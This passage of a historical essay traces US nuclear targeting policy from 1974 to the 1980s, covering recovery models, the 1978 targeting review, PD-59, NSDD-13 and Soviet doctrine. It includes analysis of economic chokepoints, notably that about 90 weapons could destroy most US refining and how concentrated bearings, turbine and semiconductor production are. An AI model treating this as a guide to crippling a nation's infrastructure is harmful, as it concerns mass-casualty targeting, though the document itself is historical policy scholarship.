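The main reason for the difference was the number of people who would survive. Boeing combined several earlier studies and concluded that recovery would take three times as long after the loss of half the work force as after the loss of half the capital. According to Jones, recovery would take at least eight or nine years if half the workers and no capital were lost. He assumed that the Soviet Union would evacuate its cities over about three days before the war, and that about 98 percent of its people would survive.

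This pattern is partly explained by a standard economic assumption that labor and capital can partly replace each other. Economists often make output proportional to *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7, for example, where *K* is capital and *L* is labor. Losing half the capital then reduces output by 19 percent, and losing half the labor reduces it by 38 percent. At 5 percent growth, recovery takes about four years in the first case and nearly ten in the second. The exponents are only illustrative, but they show why recovery from attacks on factories tends to be quick in models of this kind, since the survivors keep producing with whatever tools are left. If labor and capital had to be used in fixed proportions, losing half the capital would halve output.

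Boeing's Soviet estimate therefore required either small losses or very fast growth. Under the growth formula, a country growing by 10 percent a year must still have 67 percent of its prewar output after the attack to recover in four years, and 82 percent to recover in two. Those percentages are high for a country that had just been hit by every surviving American weapon.

Boeing also used an undemanding definition of recovery. If its machines were protected, restoring its prewar methods would take 12 to 18 months and leave it with about half its former capacity. Without protection, it would have to wait for the machine-tool industry to recover first. Boeing argued that survivors could do without the old methods by redesigning parts to suit the remaining machines and painting on corrosion protection by hand. In a damaged refinery, workers could replace missing instruments, though each barrel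 of crude would yield less gasoline. On this basis, factories around Seattle could resume some production within 4 to 12 weeks and reach half their maximum capacity in about a year.

Boeing drew much of its evidence for this view from the Second World War. At the Messerschmitt aircraft plant in Augsburg, more than 500 tons of bombs destroyed 30 buildings but damaged only a third of the machine tools, and the plant returned to full production in little over a month. In Hiroshima, trains were running again on the second day after the bomb. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved about 1,500 industrial enterprises east by rail, and within a year production rates exceeded their previous peak.

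All of these places could draw on undamaged areas. Representative Parren Mitchell told Jones that Hiroshima was not comparable to an all-out nuclear attack. Jones agreed that much of the economy around the city had survived, and said Boeing had therefore modeled the entire Soviet economy. But he also said the model used recovery factors from the Second World War, so it still relied on recoveries helped by undamaged areas.

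Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, asked what would happen if attacks came every day, every week or every month. Jones replied that Boeing had assumed the United States would fire everything it had left. That did not answer the question, because US policy after 1974 called for a secure reserve force. Workers digging out their machines and evacuees returning to the cities would have been vulnerable to that force. Boeing itself estimated that protecting all the machinery could take up to several weeks if Soviet preparations were incomplete. Proxmire also noted that US intelligence agencies had told the committee's staff in August that the evidence on Soviet civil defense was not yet in.

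Proxmire then asked whether the United States could cripple Soviet production by hitting bottlenecks such as a few rail centers, power plants and ball-bearing factories. Jones said that Boeing had looked for an "Achilles heel" in the Soviet economy and had not found one. He cited a detailed study of Soviet transportation, which concluded that no attack on the transportation system would delay recovery.

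Boeing had better evidence on American electricity. The United States had 2,700 generating plants, and half of them produced 90 percent of the power. An attack on all of them would take a great many warheads and still leave 20 to 30 percent of capacity intact. Isolating important regions from the surviving plants would require hitting about 24,000 substations. Emergency generators, locomotives and ships could power the first factories to reopen.

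Boeing calculated that Seattle-area industry could reach its normal output with 30 percent of its machines if people worked three shifts a day and fuel and lubricants survived. All the area's storage sites for these supplies were next to primary targets, so the report recommended dispersing the supplies or putting them in hardened underground storage. Boeing had found a likely bottleneck in its own region, but Jones did not mention it when Proxmire asked about the Soviet Union.

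### The Office of Technology Assessment's cases

In its 1979 study, the Office of Technology Assessment described the probable results of attacks of several sizes. One was a small US attack on Soviet oil refineries that would leave almost all other industry intact. According to the Atomic Archive copy of that chapter, Soviet farms used a third of the country's gasoline and diesel fuel before the war, and the country's entire remaining petroleum output would not meet their needs afterward. That implies a loss of more than two-thirds of the fuel supply.

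In a strict fixed-proportions model, the whole economy would shrink by the same proportion. The Office of Technology Assessment expected hardship but no collapse, because the government could choose which uses of fuel to give up. It would ground most aircraft, take private cars off the road and move long-distance freight by rail, since the main lines were electrified and the country had steam locomotives in storage. Power generation would fall by perhaps 10 to 15 percent. Students, factory workers and soldiers would replace some farm machinery, and the government might slaughter much of the livestock to save grain and fuel.

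Some of these adjustments would last a long time. The chapter suggests that Soviet citizens might eat a great deal of meat for three months and then go two decades without it. The truck factory on the Kama River would close because the country lacked fuel for the trucks it already had. An attack can therefore reduce living standards for many years without preventing a country from functioning.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the same kind of attack would probably force more drastic changes on the United States, although Soviet citizens might suffer more. American agriculture used so little of the country's petroleum that food production could probably continue. The Soviet government had long directed labor and materials by order. The Atomic Archive text adds that after an attack on nuclear forces alone, which would not threaten economic survival, money, credit and contracts would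 matter much less to Soviet production than to American production.

These advantages would have helped little in a large attack on military and economic targets. The chapter on the Soviet Union (Atomic Archive copy) describes one future in which engineers improvise around shortages and production slowly expands, and another in which hungry people eat the seed grain, the next harvest shrinks and more people starve. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell which was more likely, and warned that failure to restore a working economy could kill as many people as the attack.

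It also questioned how much the Soviet Union would gain by protecting its machinery, since surviving machine tools might be under tons of rubble or in places too radioactive to enter, and officials might not know where they were or have any way to move them. Contrary to Boeing's estimate, it found no evidence that Soviet industry would suffer less severe damage than American industry, or that the Soviet Union ran a lower risk of failing to rebuild.

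The Office of Technology Assessment was more confident about the effect on Soviet power, concluding that a large attack would remove the Soviet Union from a position of power and influence for the rest of the century, or about 20 years. Nixon's 1974 policy had a similar aim. If the judgment was right, destruction alone could have achieved that aim without a careful choice of recovery targets.

The agency also reviewed government departments' calculations of nuclear attacks. These studies counted deaths and direct damage, and they assumed that each side would strike once. An appendix, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, describes longer wars as more likely. It also states that the issues surrounding national recovery had not "even been properly formulated for analysis". The Pentagon had admitted in 1978 that it did not understand recovery.

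Planners in those studies set economic damage at 70 to 90 percent of their targets' manufacturing value before they ran the calculation. If those percentages applied to the whole economy, the growth formula would give recovery times of 24 to 46 years at 5 percent growth and 12 to 23 years at 10 percent. The departments had precise figures for damage, but plausible values for damage and growth together produced recovery times that varied nearly fourfold.

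### Small attacks on American fuel

The MIT group wanted to know how small an attack could cause the US economy to collapse. It adapted a model that Pugh-Roberts Associates had developed for the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1980. The model had 14 sectors and hundreds of equations, and it recalculated the state of the economy every three weeks of simulated time. Supply and demand did not have to balance. A shortage in one sector could reduce production elsewhere, which could make the first shortage worse.

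Sastry and colleagues first assumed an evenly spread loss of 40 percent of the population and 40 percent of every industry. Output returned to its prewar level after about 25 years, which corresponds to about 2 percent annual growth in the simple formula. They then changed one condition at a time.

When half of the casualties were injured instead of killed, first-year output was about a third lower, even though more people were alive. The injured needed food and care and could not work. This qualifies Boeing's emphasis on saving the work force, since the benefit of saving workers depends on how many survivors are healthy. Cutting off imports and restoring them over five years made little difference, but restoring them over ten years led to collapse.

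Morale had an even larger effect. Halving the standard of living people expected lowered public confidence by 20 percent in the "mild" version of the model's psychological equations and by half in the "moderate" version. Lower confidence reduced productivity and kept people away from work. The economy recovered from the evenly spread attack in the mild version but collapsed within five years in the moderate one. No one had measurements from a comparable disaster to show which version was better. The group left these effects out of its standard runs.

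The group then added a loss of transport fuel to the 40 percent attack and varied how long it would take before the surviving trucks, trains and ships could again meet the reduced demand.

| Duration of transport bottleneck | Output over the next 25 years |
|---|---|
| None | Regains its prewar level in about 25 years |
| A few months to one year | Stays below the case with no bottleneck |
| About a year and a half | Stagnates at about a quarter of its prewar level |
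| About three years | Stays at about a tenth of its prewar level |

In this model, a temporary bottleneck causes lasting damage because most of the economy is lost before fuel returns. While transport is short, people starve, factories use up their stocks, and the industries that make capital goods shrink, so the country can no longer replace its worn-out equipment.

The researchers chose fuel because transport depended on it almost completely and refineries stood close together. They calculated that 90 weapons of 200 or 550 kilotons could destroy 95 percent of US refining capacity. Several other industries were also highly concentrated.

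| Industry | Target areas containing about 80 percent of US capacity |
|---|---|
| Ball and roller bearings | 29 |
| Engines and turbines | 32 |
| Primary nonferrous metals | 36 |
| Semiconductors | 39 |
| Blast furnaces | Fewer than 50 |

The main attack on fuel used 239 weapons, less than 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal by a common measure of blast damage. Besides refineries, it struck every commercial port, the national petroleum reserve and the main pipeline junctions. It immediately killed about 20 million people and destroyed 8 percent of manufacturing capacity. The surviving shares of factories and fuel were nearly the same as in the earlier example, where 92 percent of factories and 5 percent of fuel survived and the growth formula gave a recovery time of 20 months.

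The MIT model gave a far worse result. Output fell by more than half in the first year, and nearly 60 percent of the population died within two years, mostly from hunger, because food in the middle of the country could not reach the coasts. This happened even though the researchers assumed the transport bottleneck would end after about a year. Output stayed at about a quarter of its former level for 20 years when they assumed mild psychological effects, and the economy collapsed within three years when they assumed moderate ones.

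Sastry and colleagues called their assumptions consistently optimistic, and many of them were. The researchers ignored fallout and assumed that banks would keep working, that the country could rebuild its fuel and transport systems without reducing other investment, and that officials would have perfect information about the damage.

At least one important assumption had the opposite effect. The huge death toll depended on most people staying where food could not reach them. The researchers acknowledged that survivors might move toward the farms of the Midwest and grow crops by hand, which would prevent mass starvation, but they expected output to settle even lower in that case. The United States would then have become a poor farming country whose industry had collapsed but where many more people were alive.

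The group also tried adding 92 weapons against metals, bearings, engines, motors and semiconductors. The economy was less stable in the first few years, but its long-term path was similar. The loss of fuel may already have caused most of the damage. The model may also have understated the effect, because it combined each of these industries with others. For instance, the loss of more than half of engine and turbine production appeared only as part of a 17 percent loss in capital goods. The results therefore do not show that these industries were poor targets.

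The MIT researchers had no comparable model of the Soviet Union, but they argued that it was even more vulnerable because its industry was more concentrated and its food supply weaker. Boeing had described Soviet industry as widely dispersed. They could both have been partly right, since Boeing was mainly considering new plants outside large cities and the MIT group was considering industry as a whole. Neither comparison provides a Soviet recovery time.

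### Which results depend on the assumptions

The estimated recovery time depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. SRI and the MIT group both simulated the loss of most US refining. Output was back to 94 percent in five years in one model and remained depressed for decades in the other. Neither model could calculate how quickly fuel or transport would return, so the researchers chose the rate. Sastry and colleagues criticized SRI for imposing a two-year delay, but they also had to impose a schedule.

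Better information about repairs would have narrowed the gap. The MIT group noted that new energy plants typically took ten years to build in peacetime, and that major repairs to a coal-fired power station took five or six. Boeing thought workers could run crude versions of damaged refineries much sooner. Testing that claim would have required finding out how little equipment a refinery needs to produce usable diesel, and whether survivors could make or salvage it. A few engineers studying this might have contributed more than another model of the whole economy.

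The two-to-four-year Soviet estimate is also weak because it assumed a successful evacuation, a single US attack and growth rates based on a very different war. The prediction that small attacks would cause permanent collapse is also uncertain, because it depends on the speed of repair, on morale and on whether people move to where the food is.

A more reliable result is that what an attack destroys matters, as well as how much. SRI's growth-based model and the MIT group's much more pessimistic one both produced this result, and the Office of Technology Assessment reached it by describing particular industries, without predicting collapse. All three found that losing refineries would do far more harm than their small share of industry suggests. Physical facts also support the result, since vehicles could not quickly switch to another fuel and a modest number of weapons could destroy most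 refineries. Electricity was a much harder target because there were so many plants and substations.

The first months after an attack would also matter under a wide range of assumptions. Stocks of food and fuel give survivors time to make repairs, and a second attack can take that time away. A planner could therefore make a sensible list of targets likely to slow recovery, with refineries near the top, but could not reliably estimate whether destroying them would delay Soviet recovery by three years or thirty.

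## 1977 to 1989: leadership and war industry displace recovery in US plans

In August 1977, his first year in office, President Carter asked for a review of targeting policy. The 1974 guidance still made delaying an adversary's recovery the first objective of an all-out US attack. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted the Pentagon to analyze several possible attacks, including one on 70 percent of Soviet "recovery resources" and 90 percent of all other known military targets.

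### The Nuclear Targeting Policy Review

Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, led the review, which his team finished in November 1978. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, sent the president *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (1978), a summary with his own recommendations. The team reached three conclusions about recovery, all unfavorable to the existing policy.

Sloss's team doubted that threatening Soviet recovery was the most effective deterrent, especially in anything short of general war. The team believed that Soviet leaders seriously planned to survive and win a nuclear war, where winning meant still having forces that could dominate the postwar world. Later research suggests the team exaggerated this. If Soviet leaders did define victory that way, the threat of losing their army and their control over the country might deter them more than the threat of losing their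 factories.

The team was also unsure that the planned attacks would slow recovery in the long term, though it had no doubt that they would sharply reduce Soviet output at first. Shelters or evacuation might save much of the skilled labor force, leaving it available to rebuild. In an earlier memorandum to Brzezinski, *Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) Targeting Philosophy* (1977), Brown had estimated that the largest attack in the SIOP, which was mainly industrial, would kill about 84.5 million people, a third of the Soviet population. Preliminary analysis suggested that sheltering would change the death toll from such an attack more than the toll from one aimed directly at people.

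Finally, the team had "no confidence" that the plans would delay Soviet recovery more than American recovery if both sides launched massive attacks. This was the most damaging conclusion, because the 1974 guidance aimed to maximize American power relative to the enemy. Under the growth formula, if the United States lost 70 percent of its output and then grew by 5 percent a year, it would recover in about 24 years. If the Soviet Union lost 80 percent and grew by 7 percent a year, it would recover in about 23 years, despite its heavier losses. Nobody in 1978 could predict postwar growth rates closely enough to rule out such a result.

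The same problems were worse for China. Sloss's team wrote that US planners did not understand how China would recover and were "quite arbitrary" in deciding which Chinese targets had value. The rule requiring a weapon for each of the top 125 Chinese urban areas accounted for much of the demand for weapons against China, although more than half of Chinese industry was in 25 cities. The team also doubted that threatening industry would deter a mostly agrarian country from attacking its neighbors. It recommended taking China out of the SIOP and covering it with separate plans and reserve weapons.

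The SIOP was also weak against the Soviet army, which planners had regarded as a recovery asset since 1973. It covered only fixed military installations. With some warning, Soviet troops would have left these with their stocks, and many of the weapons would have struck empty barracks. The team expected the surviving forces to be strong enough to take industrial resources in Western Europe and the Middle East, so even a successful attack on Soviet factories might not have kept the country poor.

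Sloss's team described four alternatives to the existing policy, all of which kept enough weapons for assured destruction:

- Alternative (a) kept the threat to industry as the backbone of deterrence but redefined "impeding recovery." Censors have removed the new definition.
- Alternative (b) concentrated on denying the Soviets any confidence that a war would end in their favor.
- Alternative (c) added a more reliable means of limiting damage to the United States, which would require better defenses and many more weapons able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces.
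- Alternative (d) relied more heavily on assured destruction, on the assumption that any nuclear exchange would probably escalate very quickly to attacks on cities and industry.

Under (b), slowing long-term recovery would no longer be a specific objective of the SIOP. The United States could still destroy Soviet cities and industry, but it would withhold that attack as long as the Soviets spared American cities and industry. Planners could keep the same steel mill on their list without having to believe that its loss would lengthen recovery, and the president would have a reason not to strike it.

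Supporters of (b) thought it would give the United States more reasonable aims in a war and make its promises to defend allies more believable. Opponents thought that putting less emphasis on massive retaliation and seeming readier to fight a nuclear war would weaken deterrence. Brown recommended at least (b) and wanted to consider moving partway toward (c) if the budget allowed. He told Carter that the case for changing the planned attack on industry rested partly on "our limited understanding of the recovery process itself".

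The Pentagon could make some changes without waiting for the president. In draft instructions from December, Sloss (1978, also titled *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*) asked the Joint Chiefs to divide the target list into "building blocks," packages that a president could attack separately or in combination. The Joint Chiefs were also to draw up, within a year, a limited set of targets whose loss would have "a prompt effect on the war effort." Censors removed the words identifying these targets, but the description fits the war-supporting industry that officials discussed the following spring.

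### The committee splits industry in two

The wider questions went to the Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior officials under Brzezinski. His military assistant, Colonel William Odom, urged him to move away from the existing plan. In his March memorandum *The Targeting Study Desired Outcomes*, Odom (1979) compared the SIOP's criteria with Napoleon's decision to take Moscow and stop chasing the Russian army. He wrote that planners who aimed at 70 percent of Soviet recovery capability had "little idea of the impact on Soviet forces", and he thought the impact could not be large.

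Odom judged the criterion by its effect on the war in progress. The Foster panel was concerned with the years after the war, so a small effect on Soviet forces would not in itself have troubled it. But Sloss's team had already found the long-term effect doubtful too, which left little reason to keep the criterion.

Brown told the committee on April 4 that he was not proposing a big change, but Spurgeon Keeny, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the review shifted the emphasis from cities and industry to military targets. According to the National Security Archive's account of the meeting, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the threat to the Soviet population deterred Soviet leaders more than anything else, and Brown disagreed.

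The committee turned to industry on April 26, according to *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Brown began by saying that recovery targets would differ little in practice from a general list of urban and industrial targets. Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official who had worked on the review's terms, added that nobody could usefully measure the difference. Brzezinski thought the distinction did not help deterrence much either.

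The 1974 criteria partly explain this. Two target lists that each cover 70 percent of the same economy must share at least 40 percent of it, and would probably share much more, since both would include the largest plants. A short list of bottlenecks, such as refineries, could have looked quite different. No one proposes such a list in the released minutes, though four lines of the discussion of industry remain secret.

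Slocombe did think planners could separate war-supporting industry from the rest. The Pentagon had tried to identify the key installations on its economic list that would directly support a war effort. Censors have removed the number of installations on the full list and the number the Pentagon picked out. Slocombe estimated that attacking war-supporting industry might kill 10 to 15 million people if planners took no care to avoid those deaths. Brown thought careful targeting and a Soviet evacuation could make the toll quite low.

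Slocombe's range is 12 to 18 percent of the 84.5 million deaths that Brown had estimated for the largest SIOP attack. The comparison is rough because Brown's estimate includes fallout and assumes strikes on military targets as well, and the minutes do not give the basis for Slocombe's. Still, the difference is large enough to explain the narrower attack's appeal. A president might consider it in a limited war, whereas an attack on general industry would almost certainly provoke a similar attack on US industry.

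The officials were less sure what the narrower attack would achieve. Brzezinski thought it might make sense in a limited but sustained conflict in which neither side was attacking the other's general economy. Brown said its value would depend on circumstances, such as whether Soviet armies were fighting and would be affected by the loss of the factories that supplied them. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, wanted the Pentagon to estimate both the deaths and the effect on the Soviet ability to wage war. That effect was easier to estimate than the length of recovery because it involved stocks and production over weeks or months.

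Brown proposed preparing a package of war-supporting industrial targets for the president to consider including in the SIOP. The remaining urban and industrial targets, which he described as practically the same as the recovery targets, would form a very large second set. The United States could withhold its attack on this second set to counter coercion and perhaps help end the war. This was close to alternative (b), with industry held hostage.

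### PD-59 and NSDD-13

Brown and Odom exchanged drafts of a presidential directive in early 1980. Odom would have liked to abolish the SIOP but knew that the Strategic Air Command would resist. Carter signed the result, Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), on July 25.

In *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, published by the Office of the Historian, Carter asked for plans that would let a president aim the first response mainly at "military and control targets". The military targets fell into four categories: nuclear forces, military command and intelligence systems, all other military forces, and industry that immediately supports military operations. Attacks on general industry and on the system of political control would be separate options. The president could order either attack promptly or withhold it for a relatively long time.

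Odom and his colleague Jasper Welch had argued with the Pentagon that the directive should refer to target "categories" rather than "priorities." The signed version uses "categories," so it does not rank every kind of target. But it makes general industry less central than the 1974 guidance had, and it does not indicate that the purpose of attacking industry was to delay recovery.

In October 1981, President Reagan replaced PD-59 with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. Under it, planners were to assign weapons in a general order of priority, with nuclear forces first and the industrial economy last.

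| Target | 1974 guidance | PD-59 (1980) | NSDD-13 (1981) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | As far as available weapons allow | Among the main military targets | First priority |
| Political leadership | As far as necessary or practicable | Separate option, for prompt use or a long withhold | Second priority, designed for a long withhold |
| Conventional forces | As far as available weapons allow | Among the main military targets | Third priority |
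| War-supporting industry | Part of the recovery objective | Among the main military targets | Fourth priority |
| General industry | First objective, to delay recovery | Separate option, for prompt use or a long withhold | Fifth priority, designed for a long withhold |

Reagan wanted the withholds to keep enough of the Soviet government and economy at risk that the Soviets would want to end the war. He also extended the attack on the industrial economy to the Soviet Union's allies, whose factories the 1974 guidance had left out of its recovery targets. The only recovery NSDD-13 mentions is that of the United States, which Reagan expected strategic defenses to help.

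The directives make the change in how weapons were allocated look larger than it was. In *Presidential Directive (P.D.) 59*, Leitenberg (1981) drew on official information to argue that US targeting had been primarily counterforce since at least 1960, and that critics on both the left and the right had misunderstood this. General industry was dropped from the stated aims, but it had already been less prominent in the allocation of weapons than in those aims.

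Recovery may not have lost its place in US plans completely. A month after Carter signed PD-59, Brzezinski sent him a memorandum on how much US doctrine had changed, *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* (Brzezinski, 1980). He wrote that the 1974 policy had put most emphasis on recovery targets, and that PD-59 retained this "insofar as it retains the SIOP". The new emphasis on military targets, command systems and war-supporting industry applied to all planning outside the SIOP and, within it, to whatever came after the recovery targets.

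This is good evidence, because Brzezinski was trying to show that PD-59 was a major break and had no reason to play the change down. He may, however, have been describing the SIOP then in force, which planners had built under the old guidance. Brown did not sign new instructions, in a second Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy (NUWEP), until October 24, 1980. The National Security Archive reports that the released copy covers building blocks, planning on short notice and reserve forces, but censors removed everything about target categories. It is therefore impossible to check whether Brown told planners to drop the 70 percent criterion.

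Carter lost the election less than two weeks later. NSDD-13 led to another NUWEP, which the National Security Archive calls NUWEP-82. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) dates new guidance from Reagan's Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to July 1983. This may be the same guidance as NUWEP-82 or a later version. It followed a large DIA study by William Lee on how to deny Soviet war aims, whose findings the Joint Chiefs accepted in the spring of 1982. Odom later wrote that NSDD-13 kept the general direction of PD-59 but showed less understanding of what was needed, and that little of consequence followed.

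The presidential directives are now more fully public than the instructions that put them into effect. An early release of NSDD-13, on the Federation of American Scientists page *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* (FAS), left all but two sentences classified. The National Archives (NARA) lists the directive among the documents that an appeals panel decided on in the year to September 2017, and the text is now public. Only one line is missing from the public text of PD-59. At the same point, a May 1980 draft in Odom and Welch (1980), *Nuclear Employment PD*, provides for covering China with reserve-force options, so the missing line probably concerns China. Parts of the 1978 review, including several passages on leadership and industry, are still secret. The released papers do not show how many weapons planners moved from one kind of target to another.

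### Leadership targeting and regionalization

An attack on a government could affect both the war and the recovery. During the war, leaders direct their forces and decide when to stop fighting. Afterward, someone has to allocate fuel and food, assign workers, and keep order. The Soviet state ran most of the economy by command, so losing the officials who gave orders might have delayed rebuilding as much as losing factories.

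The 1974 guidance had included leadership in the recovery policy and aimed to stop the enemy from controlling its own population. Sloss's team was more interested in deterrence. It thought Soviet leaders were especially sensitive to losing control over their society, so threatening that control might deter them more than threatening industry. By 1981, NSDD-13 treated the political leadership as something to threaten during a war to end the fighting.

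Finding Soviet leaders was a serious problem. At the April 1979 meeting, Brown said the United States did not know where they would be in a war or how they would operate. US plans covered their peacetime offices and known bunkers, but the Soviets had many bunkers, and the United States could not be sure it knew about all of them. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, said analysts kept discovering new aspects of how the Soviets protected their leaders. Most of the newly discovered facilities had existed for some time, and the Soviets were also giving more attention to mobile and airborne command posts.

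Suppose the Soviet leaders had 100 suitable bunkers and the United States knew about 70. If each attack on a known bunker had a 90 percent chance of success, an average of 37 bunkers would survive, including the 30 unknown ones. More accurate warheads would help only with the other seven. Attacking the known sites would also kill many civilians, since Sloss's team expected substantial harm to any population that had not sheltered or evacuated.

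According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the plans already had leadership options, which a president could use or withhold. Their effectiveness depended on whether the leaders would still be at the targets when the weapons arrived. Brown thought the strikes would have to come very early to succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the long withholds in PD-59 and NSDD-13, since a president who waited would give the leaders more time to move.

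"Regionalizing" the Soviet Union was a more ambitious version of the same idea. In his 1978 memorandum, Brown described it to Carter as a way to threaten central control by isolating parts of the country from one another, and said nobody had yet determined whether it was feasible. Planners might spare some non-Russian regions and hit Russian ones harder, hoping the union would break up. A divided Soviet Union would presumably have had more trouble rebuilding as a great power, even if many of its factories survived.

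Brown told the committee in April that he had only the poorest insight into the political effects. The regions might break away, or people might rally to the government. If the United States spared a region and it stayed loyal, the Soviet government could use its resources for both the war and the recovery. News of the policy might also lead the government to tighten control over the provinces in peacetime.

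Brzezinski wanted to set the political effects aside and first study how the United States could inflict more damage on the Great Russians and create fears that the Soviet Union would dissolve. Aaron suggested looking at Eastern Europe, where countries might break away from Soviet authority. In his March memorandum, Odom had already warned against replacing the 70 percent recovery criterion with a requirement such as killing 60 percent of Great Russians and 50 percent of Ukrainians, which he thought would still fail to destroy the Soviet army. PD-59's released text does not mention regionalization, which depended on political predictions at least as difficult as the economic ones that had undermined recovery targeting.

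The main objection to leadership targeting was that it might make a war impossible to stop. Aaron asked the committee whether it would be wise to destroy the Soviet leaders' central control over their forces and their ability to hold them back. If the leaders disappeared, the weapons they had been withholding might be fired automatically or by local commanders. After the press reported on PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be there to "turn off the war" if the United States had destroyed Soviet command centers.

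Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, worried more about the effect before a war. He had not seen the directive, but wrote in September 1980 that the reported emphasis on leadership and command targets could only make the Soviets feel more vulnerable and add to instability. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes has a reason to fire earlier. Stone also warned of pressure to launch on warning. Washington faced the same danger. Brown considered US leaders substantially more vulnerable than Soviet leaders, although Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, thought both leaderships would prove highly fragile.

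Officials had several replies. Brown told Aaron that the answer depended on the course of the war. He said that if the Soviets had kept a large reserve after a first attack, striking their command system could make them use it less efficiently. Slocombe pointed out that planners could distinguish military command from the national political leadership. The directives later allowed a president to leave the leaders alive to negotiate while still threatening to kill them.

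Brown's reply does not answer Aaron's objection. Aaron was concerned with whether a Soviet attack would start at all, and even a less efficient one could kill tens of millions of people. Separating the two kinds of command is more promising, but both directives put military command systems among the early targets. Soviet leaders might survive in their bunkers and agree to stop, yet be unable to pass the order to their submarines and missile crews. The withhold would work only if the United States also left them enough communications to control their forces, which would reduce the military value of the attack.

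In practice, leadership remained a prominent target. The Joint Chiefs' outline for Reagan's first full briefing on the war plans, in February 1982, listed the Kremlin leadership among the primary targets of retaliation, according to the History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. It also predicted up to 80 million American losses from a Soviet attack.

### The secure reserve force

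To attack a country again as it began to rebuild, the United States would have used its secure reserve force, which it planned to keep out of the first exchanges. Sloss's team thought the force might have to survive for weeks or months after an initial attack, along with the communications and intelligence needed to use it. In 1978 neither could be relied on to last that long.

The force's provisional targets were mostly low-priority economic ones, probably because other plans had already covered the more valuable plants. The review that Brown sent to Carter concluded that these targets did little for the force's stated purpose of postwar coercion. The review team cared more about whether the weapons would survive than about their targets, which it thought nobody could realistically choose before a war. Until the United States could find and assign new targets during a war, the team thought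 the force should have tentative ones likely to keep their value, such as bomber bases. In the worst case, the force would strike them "in the blind".

Sloss proposed that the Pentagon use its existing equipment to give the reserve more of the least vulnerable US weapons, and prepare alternative sets of targets within nine months. In PD-59, Carter ordered an increase in the reserve over the next two years and wanted it to consist of the most survivable systems. Reagan wanted the reserve to grow as fast as improvements in forces and communications allowed, and to be able to attack even hardened targets after a long wait.

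The threat of another attack could have delayed recovery considerably. Suppose a country has 30 percent of its prewar output left, grows by 5 percent a year, and then loses plants worth another 3 percent of prewar output. If the second attack comes at once, the country loses a tenth of its remaining output, which sets recovery back about two years. If the attack comes when output has returned to 90 percent, the setback is about eight months. A few reserve weapons would therefore do most harm early in recovery. Even without a second attack, people might hesitate to rebuild a refinery that the enemy could easily destroy again.

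An attacker would first have to find out what had survived and what people were repairing. Brzezinski wanted a "look-shoot-look" capability, in which US forces would locate a target, strike it and check the damage, but mainly for use against moving armies. A refinery under repair would be easier to find because it could not move, though finding it would still require working reconnaissance and communications. A weapons reserve that lasted for months would cover only the start of a recovery that might take decades, unless the United States could maintain the reserve or build new weapons.

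The Soviet Union could also keep a reserve and use it against American rebuilding. Sloss's team wanted the US reserve to be superior or at least comparable to the Soviet one at every stage of a long war, mostly to prevent the Soviet Union from coercing the United States afterward. If both governments held such reserves, each might have reason not to attack the other's rebuilding.

Reagan's directive, NSDD-13, also called for attack options to stop potential adversaries outside the Warsaw Pact from coercing the United States after a Soviet attack and US counterattack. These options would rely as far as possible on reserve and shorter-range weapons. Unlike the 1974 guidance, NSDD-13 took some account of countries that might come through the war in better condition than either superpower, by planning to keep enough nuclear weapons to deal with them.

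## Soviet, British and French plans in the same decades

US officials chose targets partly based on whether they thought Soviet leaders expected to survive a nuclear war and rebuild. During the Cold War, US analysts judged this mainly from Soviet military writing, satellite photographs and the weapons themselves. After it ended, former Soviet officers gave a rather different account, though the archives that could have confirmed it were still mostly closed to researchers.

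### Soviet targets in doctrine

From the early 1960s, Soviet military writers named much the same kinds of target. They put the enemy's nuclear weapons first, along with the airfields, submarine bases and storage sites for those weapons. Next they listed other military forces, centers of government and military command, and the parts of the economy that sustained a war, such as arms plants, power, fuel and transport. The best-known open work was *Military Strategy*, which a group under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky published in 1962. The General Staff's academy taught officers similar material in the 1970s. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) reports that an Afghan colonel who studied there from 1973 to 1975 copied down many of the lectures and gave them to the US government in 1981.

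William Lee, whose DIA study preceded the Reagan administration's targeting guidance, argued that the Soviets wanted to selectively destroy a city's war-relevant industry, meaning its power stations, refineries, arms plants and rail junctions, rather than kill as many of its people as possible. He relied mainly on Soviet military writing and on the accuracy and explosive power of Soviet weapons. A Colonel Shirokov, for instance, wrote in the General Staff's journal *Military Thought* in the 1960s that the aim was to paralyze military production, not to turn industrial regions into rubble, though he thought great destruction was probably unavoidable. If the Soviet Union hoped to occupy Western Europe, it also had a reason to limit the destruction there, since captured factories could help it rebuild.

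In the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, testified that he could not imagine the Soviets striking industry while avoiding military targets. He could well imagine them striking military targets while avoiding industry at the start of a war they thought unavoidable. He based this view on the Soviet interest in Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a tool of policy.

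These arguments are all inferences. A colonel writing in a military journal explained what an attack should achieve, but may never have seen the target list. Accurate weapons make selective attacks possible, but a country can still use them against whole cities.

### What Soviet planners remembered

John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, began interviewing Soviet officers, scientists and officials in 1990. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) presented the interviews to the Pentagon, and Hines also used them in his doctoral thesis.

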